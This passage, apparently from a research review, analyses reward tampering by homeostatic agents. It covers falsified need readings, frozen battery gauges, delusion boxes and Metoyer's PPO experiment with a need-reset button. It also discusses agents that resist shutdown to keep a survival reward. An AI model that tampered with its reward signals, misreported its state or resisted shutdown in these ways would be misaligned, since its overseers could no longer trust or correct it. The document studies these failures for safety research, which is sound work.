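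The table also assumes the worst outcome for an agent that does not tamper. An ordinary agent that already earns 0.5 per step would gain 320 by tampering, not 640. A homeostatic agent that can meet its needs without tampering gains only by meeting them sooner. Suppose it could relieve all three needs after 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, that relief is worth 0.75 × 0.99^20, or about 0.61, at the start, while immediate tampering is worth 0.75, a gain of about 0.14. Under the imbalance penalty, tampering immediately saves about 13.7.

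Even a gain of 0.14 can make tampering worth trying, because the agent may lose very little by trying. If a failed attempt wastes one step and the honest route stays open, this agent does better on average by trying if it thinks the chance of success is above about 4%. That threshold is the same under the penalty. When balance is the only goal, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so an agent that would tamper under one would tamper under the other.

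The size of the gain matters when something competes with it, such as a task or a deduction for tampering. Suppose the agent must choose between tampering and a task with a reward of 1. With the drive-reduction reward, tampering gains only 0.75, so the agent does the task, but with the penalty, tampering avoids a loss of about 75, so the agent tampers. A smaller λ would shrink the penalty, but it would also give real needs less weight.

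The penalty and the drive-reduction reward are equally homeostatic, so needs and set-points alone don't give an agent this protection. The protection comes from adding reward for every fall in drive and subtracting the same amount for an equal rise, and a small change to that rule can remove it.

For example, a designer might reward each fall in drive and ignore the rises, perhaps to avoid punishing a robot for hunger it can't prevent. Suppose the three needs again start at 0.5 and grow by 0.01 per step. The agent can let them all climb to 1 and then reset them for a reward of 3. It can do this six times in 640 steps, for a total of 18. The agent now benefits from letting its needs grow, because resetting a larger need earns a larger reward. A rule that scores a moved set-point against its old value fails in much the same way.

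Keramati and Gutkin describe another exception in their account of overeating. To model very tasty food, they add a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion, on top of any fall in drive. After $n$ portions the total is

$$D_0 - D_n + nT$$

which has no upper limit as long as the drive stays low. In their simulation, hungry agents with access to ordinary food ate until they reached the set-point. Agents with access to tasty food of the same nutritional value ate more and settled above it. They did settle, because overeating raises the drive, and at some point another portion costs more than the bonus is worth. An agent that could reset its own fullness would lose this brake and could eat for the bonus indefinitely. That last step is an inference from the formula, not part of the simulation.

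In Metoyer's experiments, some agents received a fixed bonus for each event, such as picking up a key. The bonus was not tied to any need and had no limit on repeats. In one configuration, all 20 trained agents exploited this, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. They collected about 77 from the bonus, roughly a hundred times the 0.75 that the drive-reduction reward allows. These agents repeated a real event and did not tamper with anything, but the result shows how much reward a learner may collect when every repeat is rewarded.

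### The case for bounded goals

The idea that homeostatic agents are safer extends beyond tampering. Its most persistent advocate is Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), a working paper whose early versions Joel Pyykkö co-wrote, presents test environments built around homeostatic goals. Pihlakas's essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* gives the safety argument at greater length.

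An agent that maximises paperclips without limit has a reason to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Animals don't pursue food or warmth this way. Too much of either harms the need it serves as well as other needs; overeating, for example, is bad for nutrition. Pihlakas therefore wants agents to actively avoid excess, which is stricter than mild optimisation because a mild optimiser may still treat more as better.

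Near its target, an agent also gains very little from further effort, so it has less reason to take drastic steps. Pihlakas argues that this weakens Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. Much of the damage from Goodhart's law comes from pushing a measure to extremes, where a homeostatic agent loses reward.

The agent should also have several goals, and success at one should not make up for failure at another, just as extra food does not help an animal dying of thirst. Squaring the deviations helps with this. Three needs that are each 0.3 from their targets give a penalty of 0.27, while a single need 0.9 from its target gives 0.81, although the total deviation is the same. The agent therefore does best to attend to its most neglected need.

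Pihlakas also expects that an agent that has met its targets can stop, or "do the deed and cool down". If its job is to make 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then stops. Pihlakas expects such an agent to be easier to correct too, because an agent in balance has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new targets. Pihlakas applies the same idea to safety rules, because an agent with an unlimited desire to be certain that it is safe might spend vast resources on checking.

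This argument about incentives is plausible, but current evidence suggests that standard algorithms struggle to learn such goals. Pihlakas tested three of them on a grid with a 5 × 5 interior. When more food was always better, the best of the three, a deep Q-network (DQN), scored about 19.9, the same as a set of hand-written rules. In a second version, the agent had to keep its food level within a healthy range. The hand-written rules scored 8.2 there, while DQN averaged about −91, no better than random movement. Each version of the algorithm had about a million training steps, and Pihlakas repeated the training 100 times. Training and testing on the same fixed layout raised the best average only to about −73. Rewarding moderation provides none of its benefits if the agent can't regulate itself.

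For tampering, a bigger difficulty is that "bounded" has two meanings. Pihlakas means that each goal has a best value and that going beyond it makes things worse. Metoyer means that the total reward over an episode has a limit. The essay's suggested reward subtracts a weighted, squared deviation for each goal, which makes it an imbalance penalty. This reward is bounded in the first sense because no state is better than perfect balance. But the penalty applies at every step, so an agent with this reward could still avoid 480 in penalties over 640 steps by falsifying its needs.

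Pihlakas also writes that specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal as written but not as intended, "should not be possible" in the test environments because of how they combine and limit the scores. That reasoning addresses an agent that builds up one score at the expense of the others. The agents in these tests move around a grid, eat, drink and collect coins, while the environment calculates their scores. They have no action that changes a reading or a target, so the tests can't show what they would do if they had one.

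Having several needs only partly protects against tampering. If the agent can falsify one reading but not the others, its remaining needs still give it a reason to act. But if a single action resets every reading, as in Metoyer's experiments, the agent can satisfy all its goals at once without having to balance them.

Pihlakas's essay covers part of the problem with movable targets. People will want to change an agent's set-points, and Pihlakas writes that the agent should neither resist such changes nor cause them itself, but leaves the details as unfinished work. A homeostatic agent can meet the first requirement more easily than the second. An agent in balance has little reason to resist a new target, but an agent far from balance has a reason to want an easier one, and it might get one by persuading its operators or by editing its own memory.

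Still, a limit on total reward should make a successful tamperer less dangerous. An ordinary agent with a delusion box receives a reward of 1 for every step that the box keeps working, so it has a continuing reason to protect the box and itself. This motive changes the analysis once agents can die. An agent with the drive-reduction reward receives nothing more after its drive reaches zero. It has a reason to prevent its needs from returning, but with the three needs above, doing so is worth at most 3, however far ahead it plans. It therefore has much less to gain from seizing resources or resisting its operators.

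An agent that tampers with its needs may also do nothing useful. Pihlakas regards resting when satisfied as a safety feature, which it is if the agent has really met its goals. But the paperclip maker could also rest after setting its counter to 100 without making any paperclips. The essay acknowledges a tension between keeping an agent easy to interrupt and getting work out of it. Tampering makes this tension worse by removing the drive that was supposed to motivate the work. After a reset, real food or a real charge earns the agent nothing until the need grows back, and by then it can reset the need again. Any remaining reason to work has to come from a separate task reward.

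## Whether a vulnerable body deters tampering

The most natural reply to the worry about interoceptive tampering is that a body that can really fail gives an agent a reason to keep its sensors accurate. This reply has some force. An agent can forge a video-game score without further harm because the score only counts things, but a robot that fakes a full battery reading will still run out of power. If the robot plans far enough ahead, it can foresee that a false reading leads to a missed charge, and that running out of power would prevent it from earning any later reward.

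The reply holds only if the agent loses something by dying and tampering actually leads to death. Having a body does not guarantee either condition.

### What recent work means by vulnerability

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that self-care gets harder as the body fails. In one of its simulated worlds, two agents carry food around a field and lose 0.001 units of energy per step. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. If either agent falls below −1, the episode ends.

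In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) define vulnerability as the extent to which changes in an agent's sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely. A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave by its own actions, and for a mortal agent, no outside reset undoes it either. They argue that mortal agents would adapt better to new situations and could come to care for others. Their agents would maximise "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions influence its future and drops to zero at death.

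*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) uses the related term "precariousness" for an agent's need to maintain the conditions of its own existence. Its simulated agent starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall. The agent answers or refuses requests from partners, who may protect it from damage in return. Its drive is how much expected remaining life it has lost since full health, and its reward is the fall in that drive.

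None of the three papers discusses an agent that falsifies its own readings. In the two simulation studies, the program gives each agent its exact energy or health, and no action can falsify the reading. Chen and Chen say their model leaves out uncertain sensing. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which wear or low energy degrades the sensors, but not ones in which an agent corrupts them in pursuit of reward. Freezing a battery gauge would increase vulnerability by their definition, so an agent that tried to minimise its vulnerability would avoid it. A drive-reducing agent might not, because its reward depends only on the reading.

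Chen and Chen tested whether lasting damage changes behaviour. They continued running 400 trained agents under three sets of rules: damage accumulated until death, health returned to its starting value after every turn, or health never changed. Health influenced the agents' choices slightly more when damage accumulated. Under those rules, agents that used what they had learned about request styles and partners survived about one turn longer, out of 40, than agents that did not. This is weak evidence that mortality itself changes behaviour, because agents under the other two sets of rules pursued a different objective, a social score that did not include health.

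### A gauge frozen at full

A simple calculation can test the deterrent. The robot has a charge of 0.3 and a set-point of 0.8, and the charger is 20 steps away. The robot can also freeze its gauge at 0.8 immediately. If it never docks, it dies after 100 steps, and death ends all rewards and penalties. The calculation assumes that if it docks, its charge then stays at 0.8 and it runs forever. The table gives total rewards with γ = 0.99, calculated from the reward formulas rather than measured in an experiment.

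| Reward | Docks, accurate gauge | Freezes gauge, never docks | Freezes gauge, docks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Imbalance penalty, λ = 1 | −4.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive reduction, plus 1 per step alive | 100.20 | 63.65 | 100.25 |

Under the drive-reduction reward, freezing the gauge immediately earns the robot 0.25, the most it can ever collect. Dying at step 100 then doesn't reduce its total reward, and dying at step 2 wouldn't either. When the gauge works, this reward does discourage running flat, because a fall in charge from 0.3 to 0 raises the drive from 0.25 to 0.64 and the robot loses 0.39. A frozen gauge doesn't register the fall, so the robot never incurs that loss.

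The imbalance penalty makes the frozen gauge even more attractive, because the robot avoids losing 0.25 per step on its way to the charger. Death can even benefit the robot. Suppose it also has an overheated motor that it can neither cool nor hide from the reward function, with a penalty of 0.05 per step. Over an endless life, this penalty would total 5, and dying at step 100 would avoid about 1.8 of that.

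Death carries a large penalty only under the reward for staying alive. The robot that never docks loses about 37, so it has a strong reason to charge. But the robot that freezes its gauge and still docks gets the highest total in that row. An empty battery causes death whatever the gauge reads, so a robot that can keep its battery charged without the gauge can still gain from tampering.

The deterrent also weakens the further away death is. With this discount factor, dying at step $T$ reduces the discounted return by $100 \times 0.99^T$, which is about 37 at step 100 but only 0.7 at step 500. If the robot had to choose between docking and freezing the gauge, freezing would be worth more once the battery could last about 770 steps.

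Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this dependence on the reward. Their idealised agent knows exactly how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that means certain death, as long as some other action has positive value. If its rewards are always negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever, which is the worst outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best on a scale from −1 to 0. A drive-reduction robot with a frozen gauge has no reason to prefer life or death, because all its future rewards are zero.

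The same effect occurs in ordinary machine learning. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a "termination bias", in which agents that receive only negative rewards end an episode early to stop the losses. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that test for this bias and its opposite. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that tends to stop early does well only in the −1 task.

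Chen and Chen's reward is based on survival, but without discounting it adds up to no more over a long life than over a short one (this too is a calculation). Health only falls, so every reward is zero or negative, and over a life that ends in death the rewards always add up to minus the expected lifespan at full health. The agent still tries to survive because its planner does not maximise that sum. The planner estimates how much life each action would leave the agent after the current encounter, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

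### Survival while the deception continues

Ring and Orseau examined how the threat of death affects an agent with a delusion box, which lets it rewrite its own observations. They pointed out that their original agents were immortal and so had "nothing to lose" by using the box. To make the agents mortal, they placed each agent's program inside the environment, which could read and overwrite it.

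Ring and Orseau analysed a special case for the reward maximiser, in which the environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that repeats a single action and makes the box show a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to show a reward of 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is intact. They also defined a survival agent, whose only aim is to preserve its original program and which scores 1 under the same condition. Both agents therefore have the same best policy. The argument covers agents that already know their environment, although Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly.

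The threat in this model is to the agent's program, not to the box, so the agent has a reason to protect itself while it continues to deceive its reward function, like the robot that freezes its gauge and docks anyway. The agent can also see danger coming, because the special case assumes that it still receives true information about the world alongside the false reward.

The equivalence does not extend to a drive-reduction agent with a frozen gauge, which has no continuing reward to protect. Adding a reward for staying alive gives it one, but also gives it a motive to resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest the opposite design, in which negative rewards lead an agent to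 destroy itself once it becomes capable enough, though they warn that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk too. An agent with nothing to lose by dying has less reason to resist shutdown, but the prospect of a flat battery will not deter it from tampering.

Bodily danger can even make tampering more attractive. Ring and Orseau expect a mortal version of their goal-seeking agent either to pursue the real goal or to find safety first, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. If the real goal is dangerous to pursue, the agent may prefer the box. By the same reasoning, a robot that might fall down the stairs on its way to the charger has an extra reason to stay put and falsify its battery gauge.

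An agent also has to learn that tampering can kill it, which it cannot learn by dying. Martin and colleagues prove that each time their idealised learner survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. A robot that survived several days with a frozen gauge could draw the same conclusion. Training in simulation avoids this problem by letting the learner die many times, but those deaths are not final. *Time Without Death* (2026) observes that machine death can often be switched off, reversed from a saved checkpoint or avoided by copying the model's weights elsewhere. A robot that expects someone to recharge and restart it has less reason to avoid an empty battery.

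### What a false reading costs the planner

A robot that plans with the same gauge it falsifies also loses information, the drawback that Everitt and colleagues identified. How much that information matters depends on how predictably the battery drains. Suppose a charge lasts 80 to 120 steps, depending on the terrain, and 100 on average. A robot with a working gauge can dock when the battery is nearly empty, about every 100 steps. With a frozen gauge, it has to dock every 80 steps to be safe, making 25% more trips. If rough ground could drain the battery in 30 steps, a robot with a frozen gauge would have to dock more than three times as often as one with a working gauge. When the drain is regular, a clock can replace the gauge with few extra trips.

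A robot can avoid this problem if it saves a true copy of each reading before changing the value sent to the reward function. If it can't save a copy, it may still be able to restore the gauge for one step, read the charge and freeze the gauge again. At a true charge of 0.3, restoring the gauge lowers the drive-reduction reward by 0.25, and freezing it again raises the reward by the same amount one step later. With γ = 0.99, the net loss is only 0.0025. Under the imbalance penalty, each look reduces the reward by 0.25, but a robot that looks once every 20 steps still avoids 95% of the penalty it would receive by leaving the gauge alone at that charge.

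Better self-knowledge could also make tampering easier. Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent's model of the world to track how reliable its own sensors are, so that it can cope when they wear out. The same model could help it cope with a sensor that the agent itself had frozen. Losing a sensor's information is therefore likely to deter simple agents more than sophisticated ones, although no experiment in these papers measures this.

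### Needs that no death enforces

A robot that lets its battery run out stops working, whether or not anyone rewards it for charging, but many artificial needs matter only to the designer. The agent in Metoyer's experiments has needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Neglecting them loses it reward but does not harm its body or end the episode. A social robot's simulated hunger works the same way unless the designer attaches a consequence to starvation. An agent with both kinds of need might keep its battery gauge accurate and falsify its other readings.

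Making survival depend on a need may not deter tampering when the body is simulated, because the program often uses the same stored number to determine both death and reward. In another world from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the energy set-point is 0 and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. The agents cannot edit their energy, but if one could set its own level to 0 at will, it would satisfy its hunger and escape starvation at the same time. A reward for survival would then encourage tampering.

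A designer could try to enforce other needs with an artificial death, such as shutting down a robot that has not explored for an hour. But that rule relies on a record of exploration, which the robot might also be able to falsify. An empty battery, by contrast, stops the motors whether or not any program checks the charge.

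## The direct experiment: agents that can reset their own needs

Metoyer's study of November 2026 is the only known experiment that gives a learning agent homeostatic needs and an action that resets them. Of the 80 agents with the reset action, 2 learned to finish a simple task, compared with 71 of the 80 without it. The experiment tests only artificial satiation, since no agent could falsify the reading of a physical quantity or move a set-point.

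### Two tasks and three needs

Both tasks take place in small two-dimensional grid worlds from a software library described in *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023). An agent sees only part of the grid and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and "done".

In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success and 0 for failure. Metoyer used an 8 × 8 grid with a limit of 640 steps, so an agent that finishes in 20 steps receives about 0.97. According to the page, the task is hard for standard algorithms because the reward is sparse. An untrained agent moving at random rarely reaches the green square, and until it does, it gets no reward to learn from.

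In KeyCorridor, the agent must find a key in another room, unlock a door, and pick up the object behind it, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page. Metoyer used the smallest version, which turned out to be the easier of the two tasks.

The agent's three needs, called explore, grasp and open, start at 0.5 and have a set-point of 0. Each need grows by a fixed amount $g$ at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the explore need by 0.1, but not below 0. Picking up an object lowers the grasp need to 0, and opening a door does the same for the open need, because each event subtracts 1.0. Most of the reset experiments used $g$ = 1/160 or $g$ = 1/40. If no event lowers a need, it rises from 0.5 to 1 in 80 steps at $g$ = 1/160 and in 20 steps at $g$ = 1/40.

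The agent's reward is the fall in drive plus the reward for finishing the task.

Neither task uses the "done" action, so Metoyer turned it into the reset button. One press sets all three needs to zero. The agent can press it at any time, and doing so carries no penalty except in the pricing experiment. The comparison agents have the same seven actions, but their button does nothing.

The agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects experience with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected (its "advantage"), and makes the better actions more likely. It limits how much it can gain from changing the policy in one update. Metoyer's version adds a small bonus for entropy, or randomness, to keep the agent exploring. In each setting,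 Metoyer trained 20 agents for two million steps each. These agents differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices.

Metoyer trained agents both with and without advantage normalization, a step in many versions of PPO that subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive, while tiny ones can make updates vanish.

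### Two successes in eighty

The table shows how many of the 20 agents in each setting learned the task.

| Task | Need growth per step | Advantages normalized? | With reset | Without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 | 20 |

If the reset made no difference, the probability of a gap as wide as the one in the top row would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Metoyer had expected the reset to do less damage in KeyCorridor, with about 6 of 20 agents still solving it.

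Both successful agents used the same random seed. By the end of training, one finished the task in 99.7% of recent episodes and the other in 90%. Among the 78 DoorKey failures, the best agent reached 33%, and 75 were below 5%. The nine agents that failed without a reset had a different problem, farming.

### Nearly random, and nearly satisfied

The failed agents did more than sit still and press the button. In DoorKey, agents with the reset collected the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in just 14–17%. Episodes lasted 607–635 steps on average, close to the limit.

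Their choices were close to random. Entropy, a measure of this randomness, is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation and about 1.946 for one that picks among seven actions with equal probability. In the four DoorKey settings, median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

However, the agents had learned something about when to press the button, though little else. An agent choosing actions uniformly at random would press it on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents pressed less often than that at the slower growth rate (6.1% with normalization and 9.6% without) and more often at the faster rate (27.0% and 18.9%). With normalization, they pressed about once every 16 steps at the slow rate and once every 4 steps at the fast rate. By a rough calculation, each need had climbed to about 0.1 by the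 next press in both cases.

Metoyer therefore warns against summarizing the result as "PPO learns to tamper". In one setting, agents with a working reset button pressed it on 9.6% of steps, hardly more than the 8.1% for agents whose button did nothing. Metoyer considers it safer to say that PPO fails to learn the task, that its policy stays diffuse, and that how often it presses the button adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

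This behaviour still kept the agents satisfied. Metoyer replayed the 80 final DoorKey policies on 200 layouts each. Drive starts at 0.75 but averaged only 0.018–0.043 over an episode. The discounted reward from the needs was 0.694–0.722, or 93–96% of the 0.75 cap.

### The best policy presses once and then does the task

An agent that collects 0.72 of the 0.75 reward available without the task could get about twice as much by also finishing the task.

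Metoyer searched for the shortest solutions to each layout, then added a press of the reset button at the start and, where it helped, another just before the end. On every layout, the best trajectory found solves the task and has a discounted return of at least 1.462. The trained agents received less than half that. An agent that never finishes the task can get at most 0.75, however it uses the button.

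A calculation shows where the extra reward comes from. Suppose an agent resets its needs immediately and reaches the goal after 20 steps. The reset adds nearly 0.75. The task reward of 0.97 adds about 0.80 after discounting at γ = 0.99. The needs that grow back on the way reduce the total slightly, to about 1.5. Tampering hardly delays the task, so an ideal agent can do both.

Metoyer confirmed this on a simpler 7 × 5 grid without the explore need, using value iteration, which computes the best policy instead of learning it from experience. At the slower growth rate, the best policy was to press reset on the first step and reach the goal after 12 steps. At the faster rate, it was to press reset once at the start and once near the end, which took 13 steps. The second press recovered reward that the agent lost as its needs grew back.

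The failure therefore comes from how the agents learn, not from the best policy. Someone who analyzed only the incentives would correctly predict that the best policy tampers briefly and finishes the job, but would be wrong about what 78 of the 80 agents do. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a reward is safe by working out its best policy.

Metoyer ran the layout search after seeing the training results, and the search had access to the whole grid, while the agents saw only part of it. The partial view can't explain the failures, because agents without a reset had the same view and typically solved the task in about 20 steps at the slower growth rate with normalization. Finishing that quickly gives about 0.80 from the task reward alone, more than an agent can get by tending its needs.

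### Worse than having no needs

In Metoyer's experiments, agents with resettable needs did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, even though they still received the task reward. In DoorKey with normalization, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone. Adding the three needs without a reset raised that to 20 of 20, and making the needs resettable lowered it to 1 of 20. In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded, while none of the 20 with resettable needs did.

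In DoorKey without normalization, the comparison tells us nothing, because the task reward alone produced no successes either.

Two further experiments help explain why the needs were useful when agents couldn't reset them. In the first, agents whose needs never grew back solved DoorKey sooner than agents whose needs grew at 1/160, with a median of 283,424 training steps to the first solution compared with 311,832. Metoyer had instead expected growing needs to create urgency by penalizing every wasted step. The second experiment tested the explore need by itself. It led to 11 successes in 20 at a very slow growth rate and none at 1/160, while an ordinary bonus for unfamiliar situations led to 17.

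Most of the benefit thus came from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, two steps that a person had chosen because they lead to the goal. This is a modest result for homeostatic reward, at least in this task, because a designer could have rewarded each step once without giving the agent any needs.

### A small price restores the task

Metoyer then penalized the agents for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalization. The figures below are medians from the end of training, except for the number of successes.

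| Price per press | Solved, out of 20 | Share of steps with a press | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the reset, about a tenth of the reward for finishing the task, was enough to restore success in every agent. Seven of those agents still pressed it at least once per episode on average. Agents learned fastest with no reset available, more slowly with a penalty of 1, and slowest with a penalty of 0.1.

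The result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. That threshold is low because an agent on its way to the key and the door will soon satisfy those needs anyway, so a reset relieves them only a few steps early. The threshold may be higher for the trained agents, since their first press relieves three needs and the small grid has only two.

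At 0.01, just below the threshold, the best policy presses once and then finishes the task. The trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode, and 17 of the 20 failed. Metoyer did not test values between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which behaviour changes is unknown.

The threshold penalty for an ideal agent may not be the one that matters for an agent that is still learning. An agent that acts at random presses about 91 times in 640 steps. After discounting, those presses lose it about 0.14 at a penalty of 0.01 per press and about 1.43 at a penalty of 0.1. Only the larger loss exceeds 0.75, the most that random pressing could earn. This calculation fits the jump in the table, but it suggests a different rule for setting the penalty. Under that rule, the penalty would be high enough to make careless use of the reset a net loss, not just high enough to deter an agent that already knows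 the best route. Nobody has tested which rule predicts better.

### Farming is a separate problem

Resetting lets the agent skip the events its needs were meant to encourage, whereas in farming the agent repeats those events, for example by repeatedly dropping and picking up a key.

Metoyer found persistent farming under the drive-reduction reward only in DoorKey with normalization, and it became more common as needs grew faster. Among agents without a reset, none of 20 farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The 9 agents that farmed at 1/40 are the failures in the right-hand column of the first table.

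Farming is a poor strategy under this reward. Agents that farmed at a growth rate of 1/20 kept their grasp need low, but their open need was at its maximum and their explore need was close to it. Their total reward from the needs was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, far lower than that of the agents with a reset button. They spent about half or more of their actions on picking up and dropping. Again, the learner settled on behaviour that scores poorly under its own reward.

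Without normalization, none of the agents with this reward farmed, including 60 that Metoyer trained at 1/40 with three different sizes of reward. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, with a median peak of 28 times per episode at the fastest growth rate. Almost all of them later stopped, and every one solved the task. The reset ruined learning in both worlds, so it appears to be a more general problem than farming, though two worlds are a small sample.

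Metoyer's rule labelled an agent a farmer if it repeated a rewarded event more than five times per episode. An agent that has learned nothing can exceed this threshold by chance in a long episode. For example, agents with only the task reward and no normalization picked up an object a median of 5.69 times. Metoyer therefore disregards the label for agents with a reset, many of which the rule had marked as farmers.

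### Why did the learner fail?

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the reset on one step in seven, so its needs stay low from the beginning of training and it collects most of the available relief without learning anything. It can then improve mainly by timing its presses better. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. After 200,000 steps, agents trained with normalization pressed the reset on 25% of steps at slow growth and 71% at fast growth. These rates later settled at 6.1% and 27.0%.

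Meanwhile, the reward for reaching the goal is rare. When PPO normalizes a batch, frequent bursts of reward from relief help set the scale for all the other rewards, so an occasional success may have too little effect on the update to change the policy.

The logs also show that most of the agents that failed had never learned the task, so they did not give it up for the button. Half of the agents had reached the goal by about step 27,000 of two million, and only one of the 80 never reached it. Of the 77 that reached the goal but ended up failing, 70 had reached it by chance and never learned to do it reliably. The other 7 had partly learned the task before their success rate fell. In all 7, pressing increased before success declined, but this is too few cases to establish a cause.

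Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because without it the reset still cut successes from 20 of 20 to none at both growth rates. The cause there may be simpler. With the grasp need at 0.5, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25. If regular presses keep that need near 0.1, the same pickup gives only about 0.01, and the guidance toward the goal almost disappears. The agent is left with little more than the task reward, which was never enough to learn DoorKey without normalization.

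In DoorKey with normalization and in KeyCorridor, agents with the task reward alone did much better than agents with resettable needs, so lost guidance does not explain these failures. Something about the relief itself must have interfered with learning, plausibly because frequent relief competed with rare success. These two causes are inferred from Metoyer's success counts, and no experiment has separated them.

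Other research gives some reason to suspect normalization. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that when advantages in a batch are all similar, dividing by their small standard deviation turns estimation noise into a large training signal. It recommends removing normalization and reports better validation results without it on competition mathematics. Metoyer advises against removing it here because, although doing so stopped farming, the reset still ruined learning, and agents could no longer learn DoorKey from the task reward alone.

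The entropy bonus is another possible cause. If regular pressing makes most actions about equally good, even a small bonus for randomness could keep the policy near random. Metoyer used the same bonus throughout and names it as the most important setting left untested. Such a bonus can also fail to help a learner that gets stuck. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that language models locked into locally rewarding strategies with or without one.

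Metoyer speculates that similar competition could arise in training language models, where some methods normalize rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. A model that could supply part of its own reward by assessing itself might neglect a rare task reward in the same way. The experiment does not test this directly.

### Nine hypotheses that failed

Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses before testing them, and 9 failed. Four of the hypotheses, including one that failed, concerned the logs of training runs that had already finished. Several of the failures concern topics already described. Growing needs did not speed up learning, and a penalty of 0.1 did not leave the task displaced. Few agents lost a skill they had partly acquired. Normalization did not increase the number of agents that pressed the reset repeatedly, because every agent did so with or without it.

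The other five were about farming. Metoyer had proposed a formula that used the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward to predict how tempting farming would be. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have cut the number of farmers to at most 2 in 10, but 7 in 10 still farmed. Another idea was that agents start farming because they discover it before the goal. Metoyer started some agents in the room with the goal early in training, and 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 under the usual conditions.

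Farming also failed to persist in KeyCorridor, and it did not depend on the size of the reward as Metoyer expected. The last failure was in the counting rule, which labelled all 10 agents in a control group as farmers. That group should have contained no farmers, because its agents received each reward only once. Replays showed that they were prolonging their episodes, not repeating events for reward.

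These failures mostly weaken the explanation of farming. The prediction that a reset would displace the task was registered in advance and held in every setting. The explanation is less well supported because Metoyer based it partly on analyses made afterwards.

For the last three rounds of experiments, Metoyer published a digital fingerprint of each file of predictions. Readers can use the fingerprints to confirm that a file matches its published version, but they have to rely on Metoyer's account of when it was written. The code and trained agents are public, and the 43 runs in the registered rounds took under 13 hours on one desktop-class computer, so a replication would take little computing.

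### How far the result reaches

The effect is large, but it comes from one learning algorithm in essentially one configuration. Metoyer did not vary the learning rate or network size, and both worlds are tiny. The program that detected events could also miss some door events in each training environment's first episode, and it left out grasp and open events on an episode's last step. Metoyer can't say how much these faults changed the learning curves, but the cap on reward from the needs holds despite them.

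The easy access to the reset may matter most. One action in seven was a perfect reset, so an agent could satisfy its needs by accident from the start of training. A robot that had to find the right location in memory and write the right value there would almost never succeed by chance. If Metoyer's explanation is correct, hiding the reset in this way would prevent the failure seen here. It would not stop a more capable agent that deliberately looked for the reset, but none of these agents was capable enough to test that.

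We also can't extend the success rates to other kinds of interoceptive tampering. Metoyer's agents had to keep pressing the button because their needs grew back, and training could improve their timing. Freezing a gauge at its target would take only one action. The drive would then stay at zero, leaving only the task reward to learn from. A learner might cope better with that than with a button that keeps giving reward, or it might run down a battery whose level it can no longer read.

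## Related experiments in games, gridworlds and language models

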